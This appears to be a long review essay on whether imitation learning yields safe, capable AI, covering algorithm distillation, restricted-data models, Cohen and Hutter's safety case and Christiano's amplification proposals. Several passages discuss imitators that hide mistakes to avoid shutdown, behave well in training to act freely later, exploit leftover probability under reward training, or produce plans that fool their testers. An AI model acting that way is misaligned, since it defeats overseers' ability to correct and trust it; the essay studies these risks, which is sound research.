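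Another critic blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from token to token and updates it each time, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the input. The sceptic agreed that a large enough state could in principle serve as another program's weights, but doubted that training would ever find the right updates or that the result would run efficiently enough to be practical.

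A further reply accepted much of the argument but disputed its importance. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, so a system might automate a great deal of AI research by combining what it knows, with little new understanding. The sceptic similarly thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish many day-long programming jobs without learning anything new. His claim is about longer and deeper work, such as a sealed community inventing whole new sciences over a century.

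Both sides in the main exchange think current models are bad at building on concepts that appear only in their input. The two sides disagree about whether text and stored activations could ever give a network with frozen weights enough new understanding to build on.

### Copying a learning program

Researchers have tried to train an imitator on the process of learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had reinforcement learning programs learn thousands of small tasks from scratch and saved everything the programs did. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the current observation and the history of observations, actions and rewards. This is behavioural cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss, so the training doesn't favour actions that earned more reward, even though the rewards appear in the input.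 Because the history covers several attempts at the same task, the transformer can predict well only if the actions it predicts get better in later attempts.

In one task, Dark Room, the player starts each attempt in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved over successive attempts at new goals until it was nearly perfect. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve. The first transformer needed input covering two to four attempts at a time to learn well.

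The transformer also needed fewer attempts to learn than the programs it copied, partly because those programs ran many players in parallel, while the transformer copied the history of a single player. The researchers got a similar gain by keeping only every tenth attempt of a program with one player, which made its progress look faster than it was. The original programs still reached slightly higher scores in the end.

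*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* argues that a much simpler rule could explain these results. Dark Room has only 81 possible tasks, which differ only in where the goal is. A player could do well by returning to where it last earned a reward, or by wandering if it had not earned one. No square is more than eight steps from the centre, so a player that has found the goal once can find it again. This rule also fits the failure of the expert-only transformer, because experts always found the goal and their record contained no example of what to do after missing it. A more convincing result would be a transformer trained on Dark Room that then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

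Laskin and colleagues did run one test that differed more from training. The player chose repeatedly among ten levers, and 95 percent of the time in training, the odd-numbered levers were the ones likely to pay. The test reversed this in favour of the even-numbered levers. The imitator still did nearly as well as the program it had copied, so it had evidently not just memorised which levers pay. But this task is much simpler than learning a profession, because a player can manage it by keeping a tally for each lever.

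None of these tests shows the imitator surpassing its teacher's best play, because the teachers trained until they had mastered each task. The sceptic suggests ending the records while the teacher is still mediocre and seeing whether the imitator keeps improving.

Later work has made the method more practical but hasn't settled the dispute. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applied it to longer histories with a different kind of network. It reports that learning becomes unstable when too many attempts are skipped and requires too much computation when too few are. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the trained model as inferring which task it faces, then acting as the original program would on that task. If so, much of what looks like learning could be task recognition, which works only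 if the new task resembles the old ones.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a transformer can carry out a learning rule. It shows that suitable weights exist for several such rules, then tests whether training by imitation finds them. The paper trained transformers to copy three learning programs, including one for choosing among levers and a simple form of *Q-learning*, the method behind the Breakout player. The trained transformers matched the original programs' actions, internal states and updates much more closely than untrained networks did, but the copy of Q-learning deteriorated more than the others on longer runs.

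The difference may lie in how the programs update what they know. A lever player adds each result to a running total, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well action $a$ works in situation $s$. After earning reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it makes the change

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

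where $\eta$ sets the size of the change and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Each new estimate uses estimates that earlier steps have already revised, so the steps have to happen in order. This is the kind of learning that the sceptic expects a frozen transformer to copy badly. The experiment supports him on that point, although it also shows that imitation can pick up part of a learning rule, which his more sweeping statements would not lead one to expect.

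### Models with a restricted education

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) came close to running the linear algebra experiment, which no one in the debate had run. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to material that American children meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on what was left, and a second model of the same size on unfiltered text. In the first model's output, gravity is "the force that pulls everything down" and Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces.

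The researchers then tried to teach the model mathematics from later grades by adding material to its input. Three worked examples of each type of problem helped slightly with elementary school questions and not at all with harder ones. Written explanations made no difference. Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, the model solved fewer than half as many as the model trained on unfiltered data.

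The sceptic would predict this result, but it is a weak test of his claim. A few examples provide much less to learn from than a shelf of textbooks, and Li and colleagues note that small models may be worse than large ones at learning from their input. Further training on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, improved the model on elementary questions but only modestly on later-grade ones, even when the reinforcement learning included problems from those grades. The same training helped the other model much more. So the experiment gives no sign that learning from outcomes succeeds where imitation fails, at least at this scale.

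In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld the concept of zero from networks of GPT-2's size. They trained the networks on sums with the digits 1 to 9, in which a zero appeared only at the end of numbers such as 10. None of the networks could solve problems like 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums included zero, a network that had first learned English solved more than 60 percent of such problems, and when 1,024 did, it solved more than 90 percent. Networks that had not first learned English needed about twice as many examples with zero.

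The networks therefore learned zero easily once it could affect their weights, but did not invent it without examples. Writing out steps before answering might have helped, but they did not do this. Inventing zero is also a harsh standard, because an imitator of almost any individual person would fail to meet it. Zeng and colleagues point out that more than two thousand years passed between the Babylonians' use of a placeholder symbol and the first formal definition of zero as a number, in 628.

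Another way to withhold knowledge from a model is to train it only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. It had read nothing about digital computers, so they tested whether it could learn to program from examples in its input. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, though far fewer than a model trained on the web. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

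That is a small achievement, but the model did use a notation that was new to it to do something the examples had not shown. Levine and colleagues found that such models improve slowly and steadily with size. If the trend continues, it will count against the view that new concepts must be in the weights before a model can use them. Levine and colleagues also raise a harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

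These results depend on how well later text was filtered out of the training data. The pre-1931 model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably because some documents carried wrong dates or modern footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. A model would need to pass a very strict version of this check before it could be credited with rediscovering relativity.

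The model in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* learned from text written before 1900 and was then trained with reinforcement learning to explain observations that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect. Because of this second stage, and because the designers chose the contradictions, even a brilliant answer from the model would not show what imitation alone can do.

### The discoveries of 2026

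AI has meanwhile made real discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two that frontier models contributed to while it was being written. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be undone by another polynomial map. The other is a construction in which a solution to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, breaks down after a finite time.

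These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. But training on outcomes played a large part in AI models' progress in mathematics, so the results do not show that imitation can make discoveries. Zeng and colleagues attribute that progress largely to research on reasoning and to good supervised data, and note that mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program or a grader can check the work. Some theorem-proving models now produce and check much of their own training data. Companies publish few details about their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a given discovery came from predicting human text.

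The discoveries bear more directly on the sceptic's wider claim, which covers all frozen networks, however they were trained. If the weights stayed fixed while the models worked, a frozen network can help with mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. That supports the reply that important research may need less new understanding than he assumes. He could answer that a model can find a counterexample by searching among known kinds of objects, and that inventing the idea of a polynomial would be a different achievement.

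Uzunoglu and colleagues also offer a theory of how a predictor could discover anything. It starts from an old statistical rule. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 12 of them were of species she has seen only once, then the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 12 percent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model should give to statements it has never seen. Some of those statements are true and some are false. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the probability given to plausible new statements falls on true ones, the model will produce discoveries and falsehoods in the ratio

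$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, it makes one discovery for every four plausible errors.

They tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff date. Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. People had already found these results by the time of the test, and every answer took a familiar form, so the experiment is closer to filling gaps between known cases than to founding a new science.

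The theory also suggests why outcomes matter so much in practice. A predictor may produce a true and original statement, but it produces more false ones that look just as plausible, and its training on human text gives it no way to tell them apart. As with factoring, the true ones are useful only if someone can identify them, which in materials science means making the compound and measuring it.

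## Whether the safety case for imitation survives better-than-human performance

The safety case for imitation is that a system that behaves as people do should neither take control of the whole of humanity nor let it die out, because nobody has ever taken such control and very few people would allow extinction if they had. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) sets out this case most fully. An imitator that seized control and allowed extinction would be, in Cohen and Hutter's words, "an extremely poor imitation of any human". Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, so better training should make it safer. They contrast imitators with systems that plan far ahead to maximise a reward, which engineers train to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds differently. Their claim covers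 only extinction, not harms such as fraud or bullying, which people commit every day.

Cohen had explored the idea in an online post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), and others, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had discussed it before him. Cohen imagined a group of people living in a house with a computer. Researchers would show them text, images and video, record what they typed in response, and train a program to type what they would have typed. He suggested choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions, and asked whether many fast imitations of them could stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

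However, an imitator can beat its demonstrators by a wide margin only if it often behaves differently from them. ChessFormer 1000 learned from players rated up to 1000 and played at about 1450 or above, so it should score about 93 percent against opponents rated 1000. Ignoring draws, a real 1000-rated player would win nine or more games out of ten against such opponents about one time in a hundred. A judge could therefore soon tell the program from every person it learned from. ChessFormer is harmless, but it no longer has the property that the safety case relies on. A safety case for an imitator that outperforms people must argue that the differences are harmless, and that depends on where the extra performance comes from.

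### The robot that stacks blocks

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. He finds the idea attractive because such an agent would never plan to take over the world unless its user would. But he objects that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine often cannot do what the person does and can only do something close.

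In his example, a person stacks blocks. She succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as she does. One way to measure how far the robot departs from her is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the robot produces outcome $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and the person with probability $p(x)$, it is

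$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For a robot that always fails, this is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. For a robot that ever stacks slowly, it is infinite, because the person never does that and the formula divides by zero. The closest imitation is therefore to knock the blocks over every time, even though the user wants a slow, successful stack.

Ordinary training minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) gives the practical reason, which is that an engineer can estimate this version from demonstrations, while the reverse requires the person's own probabilities. In this example, ordinary training's divergence is infinite for both robots because neither ever stacks quickly, so it doesn't favour either. Suppose instead that the robot stacked quickly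 once in a thousand tries. Its cross-entropy would be 6.56 if it failed on all the other tries, and 6.71 if it failed on 5 percent and stacked slowly on the rest. The lower value again favours the robot that fails, though narrowly.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and that users wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a human rater's score, though he admits that maximisation has problems he would like to avoid.

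Replying in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen accepted that an imitator with too little data, or one that predicts badly, could fail as the robot does. But he argued that a good predictor would learn to do everything a person does, as far as it was able. He called wanting it simply to solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI", meaning safe AI with general human-level ability. He agreed that a more capable system would be the better choice if someone could show that it was safe.

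This is a fair answer for a program that types, because it can press any key a person can, though it may lack the skill to press the right ones. A mathematician might write in one line a step that a language model can reach only by working through twenty. If she never writes out those twenty lines, a model that imitates her closely will tend to write one line and get it wrong. This makes the model less useful but hardly more dangerous, since people sometimes make the same kind of mistake. The danger comes when someone trains the model to succeed by whatever slow method works, because her written work doesn't show which slow methods she would find acceptable.

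### Whether an imitator might learn to pursue goals

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised a different worry. People plan, so a system that predicts them well should learn something like planning. It probably won't learn exactly the human process, and a slightly wrong planner might pursue goals that nobody wants. For example, a person might plan over a limited period while the imitator learns to plan with no limit. The two would usually make the same everyday decisions, so the demonstrations would give little evidence of which kind of planning the imitator had learned. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, since the imitator's mistakes might be harmless and designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

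In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, "achieve this in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on it. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. The objection assumes that the best way to achieve almost anything begins with seizing the world's resources. If so, no person in the data has ever acted in the best way, and the simpler idea doesn't fit the data. A model that acted like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a person.

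They also reject five other stories, in which some part of the imitator seizes resources to improve its predictions, takes seriously the idea that outside beings are feeding it data, continues a story about a rogue AI, carries out plans it was only simulating, or behaves well in training so it can act freely later.

In the comments on Cohen's post, Krueger called an early form of the reply "a very good argument", but he was not sure it was decisive. He pictured neural networks learning in bursts, so that one might learn to plan before it learned the human limits, and be dangerous in the meantime. That interval matters mostly if the network can act on the world before its training ends. A planner could also finish training with limits that are right for every recorded situation but wrong for some others, much as the autopilots trained to imitate pilots failed outside the recorded flights.

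A later paper by Cohen and Hutter themselves makes this last possibility precise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an ideal predictor that gives each hypothesis a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Compare two hypotheses:

- the person behaves as she always has;
- the person behaves as she always has until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.

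Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An imitator that samples from its predictions will hardly ever act on the second hypothesis.

Further training on rewards can change that. Companies commonly train a language model on rewards with a penalty, the KL divergence, for straying from the base model. A system that adopted the second hypothesis completely would incur a penalty of only about 20 bits over its whole lifetime. The penalty also measures distance from the imitator, but the distance that matters is from the person. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but her imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that presses it one time in a thousand has zero divergence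 from the imitator but infinite divergence from her. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model on rewards and found that it exploited this kind of leftover probability, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

The safety case therefore holds for pure imitators but is much weaker for systems that only start with imitation, which include most commercial chatbots. *Foom & Doom 2* similarly argues that training on text is safer than reinforcement learning, but that many of the reasons for optimism about current language models apply less and less. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect from reward training. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that the imitator presses the button drops from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

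### An imitator that asks for help

Some of the leftover probability comes from uncertainty, which an imitator could handle by asking the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator that fit the record well, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 90 percent to action A and 10 percent to action B, and the only other model assigns 60 and 40. The imitator takes A with probability 60 percent and B with probability 10 percent. The other 30 percent of the time, it lets the demonstrator decide.

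An experiment tested this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations stop looking like the agent's. More than a third of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The theorem behind the design shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator may leave out things that the demonstrator would do, but it rarely adds anything of its own. The proof requires that one of the models match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The bound is also loose, since an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could be far more likely under the imitator without violating it.

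In theory, this imitator would also be a safer starting point for reward training than an ordinary one, because it queries its demonstrator in new situations instead of guessing. But its safety comes from imitating the demonstrator closely, which also limits its skill.

### What people cannot do and what they would not do

After Grilo (2024) posted extracts from Cohen and Hutter's paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett objected to the central step in the paper's argument. He wrote that nobody has taken over humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can learn little from that about what people would do if they could. He still thinks imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts it will produce very powerful systems.

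Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually, and that few comfortable people would risk what they have for much more. He also expected many imitators, none of which would suddenly outgrow the rest. Barnett thought plenty of people would take enormous wealth without anyone's consent if they had the chance.

Barnett's objection gets stronger as imitators improve. A weak imitator, like most people, is harmless because it lacks the power to do much harm, whatever it might do with more. A system that could outmanoeuvre any government would be harmless only if it chose not to do harm. Few people in history have had anything like that power, and their examples are not reassuring. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, which is about copies of human minds running on computers, observes that large differences in power have led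 to abuse throughout history.

### What each source of improvement does to the safety case

An imitator that flies like a pilot but without the mistakes is unlike people in a different way from one that combines the knowledge of a thousand specialists. A "yes" in the table assumes that the situation resembles the recorded demonstrations.

| Source of improvement | Would some demonstrator take each action? | Would some demonstrator take the whole sequence? | Could a person check it? |
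|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one person's slips | Yes. It is the person's own usual choice. | Possibly, on an exceptionally good day. | Yes. She can say whether it is what she meant to do. |
| Voting among many people | Yes. It is the most popular choice. | Often not. Few people make the popular choice every time. | Usually. Each step is familiar, though the checker may not see why the whole works so well. |
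| Selecting whoever knows most | Yes. A specialist would give that answer. | Often not. Different specialists may supply different steps. | In parts. Someone also has to check how the parts fit together. |
| Generalising from what different people know | Not always. The final answer may be new to everyone. | Usually not. | Yes, if the system writes out its steps. Otherwise only by testing the answer. |
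| Drawing out hidden ability | It depends on the method. | Often not. | Easily for factors or computer code, with difficulty for forecasts and long plans. |

Removing one person's mistakes weakens the safety case least. A player who finds the best move 73 percent of the time would play 40 best moves in a row about once in 300,000 games, whereas an ideal low-temperature copy would do it every game. Such a streak is extraordinary, but the player might have made any of the moves herself. Averaging a person's actions is riskier than picking the most common one. If a driver swerves left around a tree half the time and right the other half, the average path runs into the tree.

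With voting, choices that each have majority support can add up to a result that no voter would approve. Suppose most clerks in an office would waive a missing signature, most would accept a late form and most would round up a claim, but hardly any would do all three for the same customer. A program that makes the popular choice on each request separately will pay claims that almost every clerk would have stopped. A supervisor who reviews one decision at a time will see nothing unusual.

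The safety case relies on the fact that few people are both able and willing to do the worst things. Selection can undermine this by combining one person's knowledge with another person's aims. For example, a system could draw on a chemist who knows how to make a poison but would not use it, and on someone who would use it but doesn't know how to make it. The system could then make and use the poison, which neither person would have done.

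Faithful imitation gives some protection against this. A perfect predictor of whole texts continues each text as its writer would, so it will continue an angry amateur's text with an amateur's mistakes. But a user can get around this protection by asking the chemist's question separately.

When a model generalises beyond what its demonstrators did, their restraint is weaker evidence that its output is safe. A model can copy a chemist's refusal to do an experiment only if she thought of the experiment and her record shows that she refused. This matters little when the new output is a fact, such as the price of a flat that nobody has valued, but more when it is a plan that somebody will carry out. Having the model write out its steps helps safety as well as accuracy, because people can check each step even if none of them could have reached the conclusion. The neuroscience models that scored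 likely and unlikely findings wrote out no steps, so people can check their predictions only by running the experiments.

For hidden ability, the safety case depends on how someone draws that ability out. Sharpening a base model's answers favours complete texts to which the model already assigns high probability, which keeps it fairly close to what people write. Retraining Maia-2's final layer, or amplifying its internal features, changes how the network acts without any check on whether a person would act that way. In chess, this only produced better moves. In a system that deals with people, the same operation could remove a restraint along with a weakness, because the training target would no longer be what a person does.

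### Rare cruelty and common faults

A vote can filter out rare cruelty in the same way that, in the earlier example, it filtered out a brilliant chess sacrifice that only 5 percent of players could find. Suppose 5 percent of people would answer a desperate letter with mockery and the other 95 percent would all send the same kind reply. A model imitating them at temperature 1 mocks one letter-writer in 20. At temperature 0.5 it mocks about one in 360, and near zero it almost never does. Losing the occasional brilliant idea may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants a system not to do anything terrible.

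Majority voting filters out cruelty only at the point where cruel and kind replies diverge. If a prompt already contains the opening of a cruel reply, the kind majority doesn't affect how a language model continues it, because the vote is taken separately at each token, given the text so far. Voting also doesn't help when the people who write most about a subject are the worst people to ask, as may be true of forums for extremists. Geoffrey Miller, who also replied to Grilo, pointed out that some groups want mass death and could train imitators on their own members. A vote among those members would preserve that wish and filter out the doubts of the few who had them.

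Voting also strengthens faults that most people share. If most people would lie to cover up an embarrassing mistake, a low-temperature copy will lie nearly every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that systems which imitate people may copy malice, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. It is normal for people to hide mistakes to keep their jobs. A copy that learns this behavior could hide its own mistakes to avoid being switched off, and its operators may find it much harder to catch than a person.

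Cohen's house of happy volunteers would address some of this, since researchers would choose whom to copy instead of taking whatever is on the web. But a dozen kind people together know far less than everyone who has written a web page, so an imitator would have much less knowledge to select from and combine.

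## Whether imitation-based systems can keep up with systems trained on outcomes

A safe AI system protects nobody if people abandon it for a stronger and more dangerous one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that doing nothing is also quite safe but doesn't improve the world. He therefore judges proposals on two practical criteria as well as safety. *Training competitiveness* is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

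Researchers disagree about how much slower a safe system can be than its rivals. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) was willing to consider one that ran about 20 times slower, but not one a million times slower. Christiano, whose replies appear in the same document, thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

### Which gaps an imitator can close

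Pure imitators compete mainly with systems that have learned from both people and outcomes. Anyone can take a base model and train it further on outcomes, so these systems start with everything that imitation provides. A pure imitator can match them only on tasks where the further training adds little or makes performance worse.

Where human errors are mostly random, the gap can be small. In competition mathematics, Karan and Du's sampling method brought a base model's performance most of the way to that of its reinforcement-trained version. But the method uses nearly nine times as many tokens, which is close to the slowdown that Christiano considered fatal. A developer could probably avoid most of the extra tokens by training another model to produce the improved answers directly.

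Imitators should also do well where knowledge is scattered among many people. A page of text may contain dozens of facts, whereas a reward for a correct answer teaches a model little about facts it has never read. Further training lowered models' scores on the neuroscience test. Training on outcomes probably helps more when a task requires combining facts, because it can teach a model to write out the intermediate steps.

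The gap is widest when progress requires a strategy that nobody has tried. In Go, the self-taught player overtook an imitating network of the same design within a day. Voting cannot select a move that no one plays, and there is no specialist to copy. An imitator could still find the new strategy by combining steps that people know how to take, even if there were far too many for one person to complete.

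### Speed, copies and delegation

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) considers an imitator that is about as capable as a person but runs much faster and in many copies, which a person could use as a staff. In her example, a personal assistant asks one copy to schedule a client's team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, then combines the results.

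A hundred copies working at ten times human speed would do 1,000 days of human work each day. But some work has to be done in order. If that work makes up a tenth of a project, extra copies alone can speed the project up at most tenfold. Making each copy ten times faster raises that limit to a hundredfold.

Copies may also be limited by how long each can work on a problem. Yudkowsky understood Christiano's plan as imitating people who work for a single day, because examples of month-long work would be too expensive to collect. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a defender of the plan asked whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each would really fail to match one scientist working for a year. A skeptic conceded that they plausibly could match that scientist, since each might need only a day or two to learn what the others had found. But the skeptic doubted that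 ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years in total, could match one scientist with a week, because none of them would have time to understand the earlier work, let alone add to it.

In a comment on his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a similar case in which he hires competent adults from a century before linear algebra, gives each an hour, and lets each leave notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, however many he hired, because its concepts take longer than an hour to absorb. If he is right, training imitation-based systems on long examples of human work would help more than running extra copies of the systems.

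### Imitative amplification

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that when people are not very good at a task, an AI could imitate a person who has help from another AI. The helper might carry out basic motions while the person decides how to combine them. The robots that learned to carry tomatoes from software-assisted operators are a small example. *Imitative amplification* repeats this process, using each newly trained model as the helper in the next round.

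*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea on five artificial tasks. One of them can be pictured as a building with 64 numbered rooms, each with a one-way door to another room. The question is where someone who starts in room 5 will be after going through 64 doors. Suppose a person has time only to look up where one door leads or to ask a model two questions.

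1. At first the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers only questions about one door. The model learns to copy those answers.
2. Asked about two doors, the person asks the model where one door from room 5 leads. It answers room 12. The person then asks where one door from room 12 leads, gets the answer room 40, and replies "room 40". The model learns to give that answer directly.
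3. Asked about four doors, the person asks the model two questions about two doors each, and the model learns from the result.

The distance doubles each round, so by the seventh round the model has learned to answer questions about 64 doors. The person never solved such a question alone, and nobody told the model whether its answers were right. It only copied the person and the previous model working together. For questions without a clear right answer, such as which flat to rent, the person applies their own standards when choosing subquestions and combining the answers.

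A commenter on Cotra's post gives a formula for the size of the team being imitated. If the person consults two copies of the model each time, then after $n$ rounds the model is imitating a group of

$$2^n - 1$$

people. That is 127 people after seven rounds and more than a million after twenty.

In the experiments, amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

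Mistakes could also build up. If the model gets 1 percent of one-door questions wrong and nothing corrects these errors, it will get only about 53 percent of 64-door questions right. Retraining in each round could average out scattered mistakes before they build up, but not a mistake that every copy makes. A model with an assistant is also meant to be more capable than the model alone, so the combined system may eventually become too capable for the model to imitate, just as the robot could not stack blocks as its user did.

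If every round worked perfectly and the process continued forever, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger writes that HCH could do whatever we want from advanced AI as long as people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. It would fall short if some tasks need flashes of insight that HCH cannot reproduce. He expects amplification to be competitive for mental work such as making decisions, but not for fine control of movement.

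### Whether a team inherits its members' values

Hubinger hopes the tree will be safe because people do all the thinking in it. Yudkowsky objects that a large team may understand things that none of its members do. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese. But if the room orders from a restaurant, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. In the same way, kind people who each see one small question cannot control a plan that none of them understands. The office clerks whose separate decisions added up to a bad payment had a mild form of this problem.

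Yudkowsky asks how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Suppose each member works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He sees no way for them to do it except by carrying out the steps of a larger program they don't understand. The program's aims would then determine what the team did, however good the members' intentions were.

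Christiano replied that he did not assume a team of well-meaning people is itself well-meaning. He thought danger came from particular processes that search hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning members could still set up a dangerous search, and that amplification works only if it can increase ability without creating such a search. He saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

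One safeguard is to tell the people in the tree never to carry out procedures they do not understand, but this limits what the tree can do. In the extreme case, if they answered only simple sums, the tree would be perfectly safe but almost useless. A claim that the tree is safe therefore means little without a description of how capable it is.

Yudkowsky does see a large advantage in *exact* imitation. An AI rewarded for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes might write one that also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, and testing whether the program solves cubes would not reveal this. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not write such a program. But Yudkowsky thinks that copying people exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. If he is right,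 dangerous AI will arrive before exact imitation does, and a less exact copy may not be safe.

Christiano agreed that the plan could not depend on perfect imitation. He hoped that a more capable overseer, built by amplification, could inspect a model's reasoning and catch harmful side effects. He also hoped that other methods could find situations where the model was likely to behave badly. In Hubinger's version, the person and the current model make similar checks whenever the model to be copied changes. Yudkowsky remained interested in the approach but thought it needed an aligned superintelligence to begin with.

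### Searching for better methods

Amplification also depends on how well people divide problems. Someone who splits the 64-door question into one door and 63 doors, instead of two halves, will need 64 rounds of training instead of seven. A model that imitates this person learns the slow method. To find a better method than people use, the system would have to go beyond imitation by trying many ways of splitting problems and keeping those that work.

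Flashes of insight raise the same difficulty. A team could make up for a lack of insight by generating a huge number of ideas and testing each one. But a powerful search may find an idea that fools the testers instead of one that works, according to a comment on Yudkowsky's post. One response, in the same comment, is that the team testing ideas can be much larger than the search that produces them. The team might also be able to divide the testing into parts that people understand. This makes amplification more plausible for problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, but the system's safety then depends on the checking rather than on its resemblance to people.

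### Approval-directed agents

Another of Christiano's proposals copies a person's judgement instead of her actions. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly she would rate each possible action if she thought about it carefully, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[r_H(a)]$$

where $r_H(a)$ is her rating of action $a$. An imitator would instead predict what she would do herself.

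An imitator and an approval-directed agent can behave very differently because people can often judge better than they can perform. Suppose a chess player finds the best move in a position 30 percent of the time, but recognises it 90 percent of the time when shown all the options. An imitator of her sampled at temperature 1 would play it 30 percent of the time, while an approval-directed agent, which picks the move it predicts she would rate highest on reflection, could play it about 90 percent of the time. The agent would still miss good moves that she underrates, which a system trained on the results of games could learn to play.

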